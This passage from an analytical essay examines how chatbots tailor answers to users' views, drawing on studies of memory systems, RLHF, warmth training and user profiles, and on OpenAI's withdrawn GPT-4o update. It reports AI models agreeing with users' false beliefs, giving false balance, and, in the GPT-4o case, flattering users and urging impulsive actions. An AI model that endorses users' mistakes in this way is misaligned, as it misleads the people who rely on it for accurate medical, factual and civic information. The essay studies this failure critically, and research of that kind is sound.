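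**Shared public error.** With the experts at 60, the users' average view of 50 is 10 points too low. The chatbot passes on half of that error, so its answers average 55. The users still disagree with one another as much as before, but this doesn't change the average.

Economists and political scientists debated whether voters' errors cancel out long before chatbots existed. If nine voters in ten chose at random, they would split about evenly, and the informed tenth would decide most elections. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, calls this idea the "Miracle of Aggregation" and rejects it because voters' errors tend to point the same way. His evidence in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) includes a survey that asked whether "too many immigrants" was a reason the American economy wasn't doing better. 47% of non-economists called it a major reason, while 80%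 of economists said it was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the overall gap between economists and the public only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little.

The survey dates from 1996, and American opinion on immigration has changed since then. But Caplan's general point still seems right, and it applies to chatbots too. If a chatbot tailors its answers to users who share an error, that error won't cancel out.

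Errors are especially unlikely to cancel out where expert opinion sits at one end of the scale. Suppose four users in five agree with doctors that the chance of vaccines causing autism is practically zero, and the fifth puts it at 50%. With λ = 0.5, the fifth user reads 25%, and the average answer is 5%. No answer can err in the other direction to offset this, because a probability can't be below zero. The reply that users' quirks cancel out is therefore weakest where experts agree most, which makes chatbots' reluctance to depart from the consensus on those questions more important.

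**Unequal tailoring.** In the table's third case, the public is right on average, but the chatbot moves its answers 60% of the way from the expert view towards users below 50 and only 20% of the way towards those above. The answers average 45.2. They are closer to the expert view than in the original case, 9.6 points away on average instead of 12, but they now pull the public's average down.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a large imbalance of this sort. They gave six leading models the same political survey questions and changed only how the person asking described themselves. On the 500 questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, the models' answers moved about eight times as far to the right for a conservative Republican as to the left for a progressive Democrat.

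This need not mean that the models deferred to conservatives eight times as readily, because their default answers already resembled those of Democrats and so had less distance to move towards those of a progressive. Suppose that, on a scale from left to right, the default answer is 30, the progressive is at 20 and the conservative is at 80. A model that covers half the distance to each user moves 5 points left for the progressive and 25 points right for the conservative. Whether or not the models defer equally to both, the average answer shifts to the right, in this example from 30 to 40. The study compared the models with voters rather than experts, so it doesn't show whether this shift moves the average away from expert opinion.

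The same study suggests that the lean is hard to measure. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified person wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the answer Democrats preferred. When asked to describe this person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of what looks like a model-wide lean may therefore be tailoring to an imagined academic, and λ may not be zero even in a test with no user profile.

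The table's last column shows errors clustered by group. The overall average is right again, and the average size of the errors is the same as in the original case. But both members of the first group read 35 and both members of the second read 65, so the errors within each group are identical. If the first two users compare notes, they will find that the chatbot told them the same thing and may take that as confirmation.

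Answers would cluster somewhat even if they were perfectly tailored to each individual, because people in a group often hold similar views. Demographic labels increase the clustering by removing the remaining differences. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models demographic profiles and checked how well their answers matched people's values. For five of the models, the profiles improved the match with the group's average, but they did so by pulling answers towards that average rather than capturing individuals' values. The study measured agreement with values, so it doesn't show that factual answers cluster in the same way, but the same mechanism could easily affect them.

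However, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signs of the same identity, such as an explicit label, a name or a dialect, changed models' behaviour in different ways. Responses to different groups with the same kind of cue were more alike than responses to one group with different cues. Members of a group who reveal their identity in different ways may therefore get different errors, so the group's errors would no longer cluster. Errors might instead cluster by how people write, since everyone who writes in a given dialect could still get the same shift.

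Clusters matter when the consequences are local. Measles can spread through a town where most parents refuse the vaccine, even if the country's average opinion of vaccines is exactly right.

The chatbot never observes *b* directly. It can only estimate *b* from a remark, a label or a survey answer, and people's answers vary from one occasion to the next. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested how far models allow for this variation in financial advice, using real households' answers to a question about risk. Statistical theory implied that advice should respond only a third as strongly to these answers as to perfectly reliable ones. Five models responded 96% to 100% as strongly as they did when told that the answers were very reliable, and two Claude models responded 89% and 77% as strongly. If chatbots treat political remarks similarly, they will tailor their answers to passing moods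 as though these were settled convictions. These errors should mostly cancel out across users, but they make each person's answer less accurate.

### Why a correct average may not be enough

As with the cold remedies, a correct average does not help the individual. If a chatbot tells one parent to give their child half the right dose of a medicine and another to give one and a half times the right dose, both children get the wrong dose even though the average is correct.

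An average can also hide most of the error from a researcher. For any set of answers:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, which measures how widely the errors spread around their average. With the experts at 60 and λ = 0.5, the average error is −5, and its square is 25. The variance is 200, so the mean squared error is 225. A study that reported only the average answer would capture a ninth of that error.

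Even public outcomes can go wrong when the average answer is right, because many decisions depend on a threshold. Suppose the scale measures how serious a flood risk is, the experts say 50, and households buy insurance if they believe the risk is at least 40. If all five households get an untailored answer of 50 and fully accept it, they all buy insurance. If they instead accept tailored answers of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the household told 30 goes uninsured. The household told 70 buys the same insurance it would have bought at 50, so its error doesn't offset the first household's.

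Cancellation helps the defender of Williams most in elections, provided the public has no shared error for the chatbot to pass on. When a majority decides, the outcome often depends on the view of the voter in the middle, and in the original case that voter still reads 50.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same *w* for every user and every answer, however surprising the answer is. Real people may discount an answer more heavily the further it lies from their own view. Someone who distrusts the chatbot may ignore it, or take its support for a policy as a reason to oppose that policy, which would make *w* negative. Some people never ask the chatbot. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants had to type a short code to see the personal assistant's number, and 20 of the 69 never obtained it in ten rounds.

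The formula also tracks a user's position but not their confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why confidence matters. Suppose a user states a hunch and asks for evidence, and the chatbot chooses examples that fit the hunch. A reasonable user who mistakes them for a fair sample will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. With λ = 1, the formula would show no change.

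A single exchange is a poor model of months of conversation. If the five users each had five chats and nothing else changed, the gap of 80 would shrink to about 26 without tailoring and about 47 with λ = 0.5. But the chatbot or the user would probably change over that time. The chatbot may learn more about the user and tailor its answers more closely. The user may learn to allow for flattery, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, or grow more and more certain of something false, as in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

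Finally, the formula treats the chatbot's sources as fixed, although people publish what they learned from chatbots and developers train new models on what people publish. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Each person starts with a noisy estimate of some fact, then learns from acquaintances and from an AI system that averages everyone's current beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing, but not necessarily on the best estimate their original information would support. If the system updates too quickly on beliefs it helped to form, practically no way of weighting people's views reliably improves on having no AI across the range of social networks considered. The modelled system learns only from the public, with no separate expert position to draw on. A chatbot trained largely on textbooks and journals should be less vulnerable to the loop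 than one that developers keep retraining on its users' conversations.

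## How a chatbot collects and stores information about a user

If a chatbot seems to remember Ana a month after their last conversation, the product has stored some text about her and given it to the model along with her new question. The chatbot can tailor its answer only to the description of Ana in this text, which may not match her.

### From instructions to guesses

Custom instructions are the most explicit information a user can supply. They are notes saved in the settings, which the product passes to the model in later chats. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and a reminder that the user teaches English, but a user could just as easily enter a political view, such as that they are a libertarian.

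Opinions in the current chat are slightly less explicit. Ana may write that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, or she may ask why economists keep exaggerating the job losses, which reveals nearly as much about her opinion. Either way, the model's input includes her exact words and its own earlier replies.

A saved memory is a short note that a chatbot keeps after a chat ends. Users can ask for one, but the chatbot can also select details from what they say and save them without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unprompted.

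Past chats contain far more than these notes do, including things a user wrote for somebody else. A student who drafts the conservative side of a school debate leaves a chat history that looks conservative.

Some products can also read a user's other accounts. People who opt in to Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can connect Gmail, Google Photos, their search history and their YouTube history. Google says they can then ask Gemini what they searched for last month. A year of YouTube history may also reveal a user's politics, even if the user never meant to share them with a chatbot.

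Finally, a model can guess details that a user hasn't given. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), LLMs can infer a user's race, gender, age and social class from word choice, phrasing, location and hobbies. A user's name offers similar clues.

Errors from such guesses are likely to cluster, since other people with Ana's name or in her town may get the same shifted answer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google blurs a location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with someone's chats. This protects privacy, but all of those users would share any effect of the stored location on answers.

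### What the model still sees with memory switched off

Switching memory off takes away the saved notes and past chats. The current conversation stays, and so do ChatGPT's custom instructions, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's memory explained*. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that models can often still see the user's full name, approximate location and usage metadata (records of how the person uses the product).

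Google always collects some location data from people who use Gemini. By default, it uses the general area of their internet connection or the home or work address in their Google account, so that the chatbot can answer questions about the weather. OpenAI's ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations, even with personalisation off.

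A ChatGPT user can get less personalised answers by choosing the "Unpersonalized" setting for a temporary chat. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, this setting removes memory, custom instructions and plugins (add-on tools). The "Personalized" setting can use all of them but keeps the new chat from adding to memory. The user has to choose before sending the first message. In Gemini, switching off Personal Intelligence for one chat removes past chats, saved instructions and connected accounts, though the model can still use anything the user has already typed in that chat.

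An experiment that compares a chatbot's answers with memory on and memory off may measure only part of the effect of personalisation. If the model also adjusts its answers to names and places without using memory, both sets of answers will include that adjustment and the comparison will miss it.

### How a memory system works

Suppose Cara believes antibiotics cure colds. She tells a chatbot that they cleared up her last cold in a week and that she wants more. The chatbot replies that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics act only on bacteria, and that her cold would probably have gone away within a week anyway. Cara answers that antibiotics have always worked for her, and the conversation ends.

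The memory system first extracts lasting facts about the user, typically by instructing a language model to pick them out of the conversation. The model writes something like "User believes antibiotics cure her colds." The system then merges the new statement with any related ones it has already stored, so five chats about colds may leave a single sentence.

The chatbot then stores the result. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used storage systems that developers can add to a chatbot. Mem0 keeps plain sentences, Zep keeps a network of linked facts, and MemOS attaches details such as the date.

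Three months later, Cara asks what to take for a sore throat and a runny nose, and the system searches her stored notes for relevant ones. A common method is to convert each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the list for Cara's question with the lists for her notes and retrieves the closest matches. Her question doesn't mention antibiotics, but a note about colds is close enough in meaning for the system to retrieve it.

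Finally, the system gives the retrieved notes to the model. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, the model received the heading "Available memories", then the notes as a bulleted list, then the question. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes per question. Cara's one note does not indicate that anybody corrected her.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The big chatbots have their own memory systems, which have moved from notes that users ask for towards automatic summaries. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes this change in ChatGPT. The 2024 version wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that selects what to remember from past chats without being told. The 2026 version relies on this process and also updates what it has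 stored, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed in August to say that they went. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to about a fifth and planned to extend the feature to free users.

ChatGPT searches a user's history for context only when this seems likely to help. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it may also use what it finds to write a better web search. This is useful for finding restaurants, but on a contested question, memory could influence which sources the model reads before it starts to write.

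Users can read, correct or delete a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary can omit details that ChatGPT still uses. A list of sources may also appear under an answer, though it may not show everything that shaped the answer. Deleting a chat can leave behind a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often without removing the original information. OpenAI turns the newer memory off by default for healthcare customers and in regulated workspaces.

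Gemini's memory of past chats is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Users can switch it off, edit a summary of what Gemini has learned, or use a temporary chat, which Gemini will not remember. While memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from earlier chats to personalise answers. Users can also import memories from a rival chatbot by asking it to describe what it remembers about them and pasting its reply into Gemini, so mistakes in the rival's memory can carry over.

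Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for organisations on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, and that users can open, edit or delete each one. They can also pause memory, erase all of it, or use an incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory.

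For contested questions, the most important difference is that Claude does not store information about politics, religion, health or similar subjects unless the user opts in. Its notes should therefore leave out many of the views a chatbot might echo. But Claude does remember people's jobs and the places in their lives, and a model might guess their politics from these. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their old chats, which may still contain political remarks.

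### How storage can keep the mistake and lose the correction

Bensal and colleagues built a test called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests) from 398 multiple-choice questions in science and medicine and 200 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For each question or dilemma, a language model invented a belief that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two language models then acted out a short conversation in which a user asserted the belief, an assistant politely corrected it, and the user usually held firm.

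The researchers then asked each of five models the original question with no context, with the whole conversation, and with notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had made from the conversation. To measure sycophancy, they took the questions that a model got right with no context and calculated the share on which it switched to the answer that fitted the user's mistaken belief.

The table gives this share, in per cent, for Mem0, which had the largest effect on the moral questions.

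| Model | Moral, conversation in view | Moral, Mem0 notes | Science, conversation in view | Science, Mem0 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 |

Three memory systems, five models and two sets of questions gave 30 comparisons between notes and the full conversation, and sycophancy was higher with the notes in 29 of them. Bensal and colleagues summarise the increase as up to 40%, although the largest gap, for Kimi K2.5 on the moral questions, is nearly 54 percentage points.

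Their explanation is that Mem0 records what the user said and drops what the assistant said. In one conversation about studies comparing the health of vegetarians and meat-eaters, the user insisted that the two groups smoke about equally, and the assistant repeatedly explained that smoking often differs by diet and can distort such studies. Mem0 stored the user's belief and none of the objections. On the related exam question, the model then switched from its correct answer to the one the user's belief implied.

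Further experiments support this explanation. Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the user's mistake in some conversations and firmly disagree in others. With Mem0, this made almost no difference on the moral questions, where sycophancy was 43.7% after agreement and 42.1% after disagreement. With Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's words, sycophancy was 24.8% after agreement and 15.7% after disagreement. The user's reaction mattered far more. With Mem0, sycophancy fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user eventually accepted the correction. So if Cara had conceded the point about antibiotics, her note would probably have recorded that.

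Replacing the notes with prose summaries of the conversation cut sycophancy roughly in half, and the length of the summaries hardly mattered, so brevity doesn't seem to be the problem. On the moral questions, a full conversation produced more sycophancy when it was laid out as a list of memories (21.4%) than when it had minimal framing (12.6%), perhaps because models treat a list of memories as a cue to use them. Changing what the system stores can remove much of the sycophancy, so it is not an inevitable result of having a memory.

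The large numbers all come from the moral questions, and a "wrong" answer to some of those is weak evidence of error. The questions were screened for controversial cases, but in one example a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the test counts running away as the wrong answer, though many sensible parents would disagree. The questions are also worded in terms of what "the user" should do, so a model might reasonably treat a note about the user's values as relevant.

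The effect was much smaller on questions of science and medicine, where experts do have an answer. With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 repeated the user's mistake on about 4% of the questions it could otherwise answer, up from 1.5%. That fits the earlier finding that models mirror people most on questions of value. The chatbot would most likely tell Cara again that antibiotics won't help. But if many people share her belief, a few extra wrong answers in every hundred could still lead many of them to ask doctors for antibiotics they don't need. Those errors wouldn't cancel out, because few people make the opposite mistake about colds.

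The memory systems moved models towards the user's view, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers had the user hold the correct view, Mem0's notes led models to correct 87% of their initial mistakes on the moral questions and 38% on the scientific ones. In the formula for a chatbot's answer, this kind of memory raises λ, the degree of tailoring, without changing the model-wide lean. Whether it leaves the public better or worse informed therefore depends on what people already believe.

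Bensal and colleagues tested add-on systems, not the memory built into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so it is unclear how far these results apply to those chatbots. The broad summaries that ChatGPT now writes may or may not preserve corrections better than Mem0's sentences do. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. A system could do well on all three and still store Cara's theory of colds without the reply to it.

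### When memories intrude on questions they have nothing to do with

An accurate note about a user can still do harm if the system supplies it at the wrong moment. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call this problem over-personalisation and study it in *OP-Bench*. They took long-running conversations involving 20 people, treated these people as a chatbot's users, and wrote 1,700 questions to detect three faults. A quarter of the questions test whether the model brings personal details into an answer that doesn't need them. Slightly fewer test for sycophancy, and the remaining half test whether the model gives the same person nearly identical answers to different questions.

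Researchers ran six models with and without several memory systems and scored the answers, using a language model to judge irrelevance and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

Those figures overstate the danger to accuracy, because half of the questions measure repetition, which is tedious but not false. A model without memory also has hardly any personal details to bring up unnecessarily, so it automatically gets almost full marks for relevance. The 100 questions about factual sycophancy are more informative. Each contains a factual mistake related to the user's profile and tests whether the model accepts it. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and 44 with Mem0. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 61, and Qwen3-32B from 92 to 54.

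These drops are much bigger than the ones MIST found for science and medicine. One likely reason is that MIST asks a neutral exam question and leaves the user's mistake in the notes, whereas OP-Bench puts a mistake in the question. People who hold a mistaken belief often include it in their questions. The models in OP-Bench are also older and mostly weaker, so current ones may be better at resisting users' mistakes.

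In another 200 questions, the user referred to something that had never come up. Adding a memory system made some models worse at rejecting these false memories. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and 22 with Mem0.

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to retrieval. The systems they tested usually retrieved stored notes even when none had much to do with the question. The models then gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length, and this held across all the types of question in the study. Attention is the weight a model places on each part of its input while it writes, and it is only a rough guide to what influenced an answer.

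Stricter matching would keep out unrelated notes, but not notes that are close in subject and still irrelevant. For example, a keen runner's question about why a marathon is 42 kilometres long would match notes about their running, but the answer does not need to include a training plan. This problem is worse with contested questions. When Ben asks how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, the most similar stored note is likely to be the one that records his opinion that it would eliminate 4%, so a search for similar notes will tend to retrieve an opinion that should not affect the answer.

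## Why models shift their answers towards the user

A model can be given Ben's opinion without adopting it. If the model is given his estimate that 4% of low-paid jobs will disappear, it could still answer that economists expect 2%. If the answer shifts towards 4%, the most likely cause is the model's training, and most researchers look first at the stage where people rate its answers.

### How ratings can reward agreement

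Suppose a rater sees two replies to Cara, who wants antibiotics for her cold. One explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The other agrees that they will probably help, since they have helped her before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows from the rater's choice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.)

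The model that learns to predict raters' choices, called a reward model, gives every answer a score. In the most common version:

chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters split evenly, the scores are equal. If 60% prefer the reply that agrees with Cara, that reply must score about 0.4 higher.

Developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers while limiting how far it moves from the original model. In an idealised version of this step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

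Suppose the original model agrees with Cara in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies always score 0.4 higher than correcting ones. After training with β = 1, it agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees nearly two thirds of the time, although raters preferred the agreeing replies by only 60 to 40. A model that originally agreed with her in just 1% of replies would reach only about 7% at β = 5. Training has little agreement to amplify when the model already answers a question correctly almost every time. This may be one reason models resist users better on vaccines than on veganism.

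Shapira and colleagues describe the raters' bias as a preference for whatever view the user's message signals, so a reward model can favour agreement with both Ana and Ben on the same question without favouring either side of the debate. Balancing the training data between left and right would not remove this bias. Training with such a reward model therefore raises λ rather than the model-wide lean.

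Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that shared mistakes matter most when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. If they are right, training would reward agreement with common mistakes more than with unusual ones, because more raters hold them. Common mistakes, unlike unusual ones, also don't cancel out across users.

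Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

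These reward models scored truthful replies higher on most questions, but on a large minority they scored agreement with the user higher. The scores also predicted the chatbot's behaviour when the researchers had it write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. The more replies it wrote, the more the selected replies agreed with the user on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and the less they agreed on the others.

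### How much agreement raters want

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examine the ratings and separate warranted agreement from inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The distinction matters because a test that counts all agreement as sycophancy penalises a model for telling users they are right when they are.

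An LLM judge assigned each user's claim to a category, such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). It matched the majority of three human annotators in 92% of 299 test cases. In all 24 disagreements, the judge flagged inappropriate agreement where the human majority did not, so the study's absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high.

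The first of the paper's three studies applied this judge to three public collections of ratings. The ratings in HH-RLHF come from paid workers, who chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Those in Chatbot Arena come from members of the public comparing two models, and those in Community Alignment come from annotators in five countries. The table compares the replies people preferred with the ones they rejected.

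| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. On valid factual claims, where a good reply should agree, people in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by over 14 points. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

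Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings don't support a simple story in which people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. That seems right, but the ratings could still be part of the cause. Excluding ties, people in the first two collections chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in Cara's example, and hard training can turn a preference of that size into a strong habit. Even ratings that reward agreement only with true claims could teach a model to agree in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. They didn't train a model on the ratings, so their study can't show what a model would learn from them.

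In the second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined automated judges, which developers use to score far more answers than people could. A judge told to reward supportive answers needs criteria for what "supportive" means. The researchers searched 3,602 values for ones likely to go wrong and picked 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They asked the model Claude Opus to write the criteria and did not mention sycophancy. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

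They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps. For each value, one copy learned from criteria that emphasised it and another from criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 values. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

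An effect of 3 points is small, especially since the researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble. Twenty values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can lead a model to agree too much, but not how often companies write such criteria.

### Training a model to sound warm

Companies also train chatbots to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this affects the content of their answers as well as the tone.

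Three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen. Then they compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

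The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The rise was 8.6 points in medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract describe the worse cases, not the average. When the user said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points.

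When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe this result as warm models being about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs. In their example, a user thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker, while the warm model called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said declassified American documents had supported the idea of an escape.

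Most of the damage did not depend on the user's opinion, however, since the gap was already about 7 points when the user stated none. Asked only whether the Moon landings were real, a warm model gave a false balance, answering that there were "lots of differing opinions". Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models tailor their answers more and also make errors that they could repeat to every user.

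Training a model on any new text can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models still scored normally on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on such tests would probably have missed the problem.

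These results cast some doubt on the idea that a chatbot can safely adapt its style to each user without changing the substance of its answers. The training replies were supposed to differ from the originals only in style, and a check of 50 of them supported this, but the models' answers still changed in substance. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. In the worst case, when the question contained a false belief, the error rate rose by 14 points. Someone who sets their chatbot to be friendly may also be giving up some accuracy. However, the models in the study date from 2024, and a company that rewards accuracy as well as warmth might avoid much of this loss of accuracy.

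### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because it was too sycophantic. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

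OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

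Shapira and colleagues suspect that feedback produces the most sycophancy when the person rating an answer is also the person who asked the question, which is usually true of thumbs-up ratings. The OpenAI episode fits their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the company changed several things at once.

The update also passed OpenAI's checks. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, which it promised to change. This episode counts against Williams's argument that commercial incentives keep chatbots accurate, since the company's own measure of what customers liked favoured a sycophantic model. It also supports him a little, because public embarrassment led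 OpenAI to reverse the change.

The update also included changes to memory. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no data on this. In its first statement, OpenAI promised more personalisation as part of the remedy, so that users could choose how ChatGPT behaved.

### What a user profile adds

The third study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues measures how personal information affects an already trained model. The researchers started with 953 invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long chat history. They wrote 3,298 messages in these people's voices, each designed to get a chatbot to accept a claim it should have challenged. A typical message might treat someone's expertise in one field as expertise in another.

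Fourteen models answered every message, first without context and then with various kinds of context. Without context, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. The table shows how that rate changed.

| Context before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
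| The user's own chat history | +1.7 |
| A very different person's chat history | +2.2 |
| The user's own profile, then the maths conversation | +2.4 |
| The user's own profile, then the user's own chat history | +3.5 |

Adding the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. On factual claims, which matter most for expert opinion, the average increase was about 5 points. When a long conversation about maths separated the profile from the message, adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 3.9 points instead of 7.

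Somebody else's profile made almost no difference on average, so a profile makes models more agreeable only when it fits what the user is saying. In this experiment the fit was unusually good, because the researchers had built each message around its sender's traits. If a nurse claims that her training makes her a good judge of shares, her own profile supports at least part of the claim, while a retired mechanic's profile would not. Most real questions are less closely connected to the asker's life, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that their figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary use. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the effect with reasoning is unknown.

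The results for chat histories are harder to explain as tailoring. A stranger's history raised inappropriate agreement at least as much as the user's own, although it contained no information about the user. A long stretch of personal, sociable conversation may lead a model to remain accommodating, whoever it is talking to. That would resemble the effect of warmth training, but the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

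### Stating an opinion and describing oneself

Users who tell a chatbot what they think often also reveal something about who they are, but experiments can separate the two. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Sean Kelley and Christoph Riedl gave nine models about 500 hard philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with ten possible answers. The user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer chosen at random. In half the tests, the model also received a profile of the user's age, education, income and personality.

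The user's opinion accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. On the philosophy questions, it lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points without the profile and 15 with it. On the law questions, it lowered accuracy by 15 points without the profile and 16 with it. Adding the profile did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models adopted the wrong answer to a philosophy question. In one test, Mistral Small adopted the wrong answer less often with the profile (57% of the time) than without it (68%).

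These profiles contained nothing about philosophy or law, and the researchers paired them with questions at random. The test therefore shows that giving models a user's age and temperament doesn't make them much more deferential on exam questions. It is weak evidence of how models behave when their memory records the user's views on the subject of the question.

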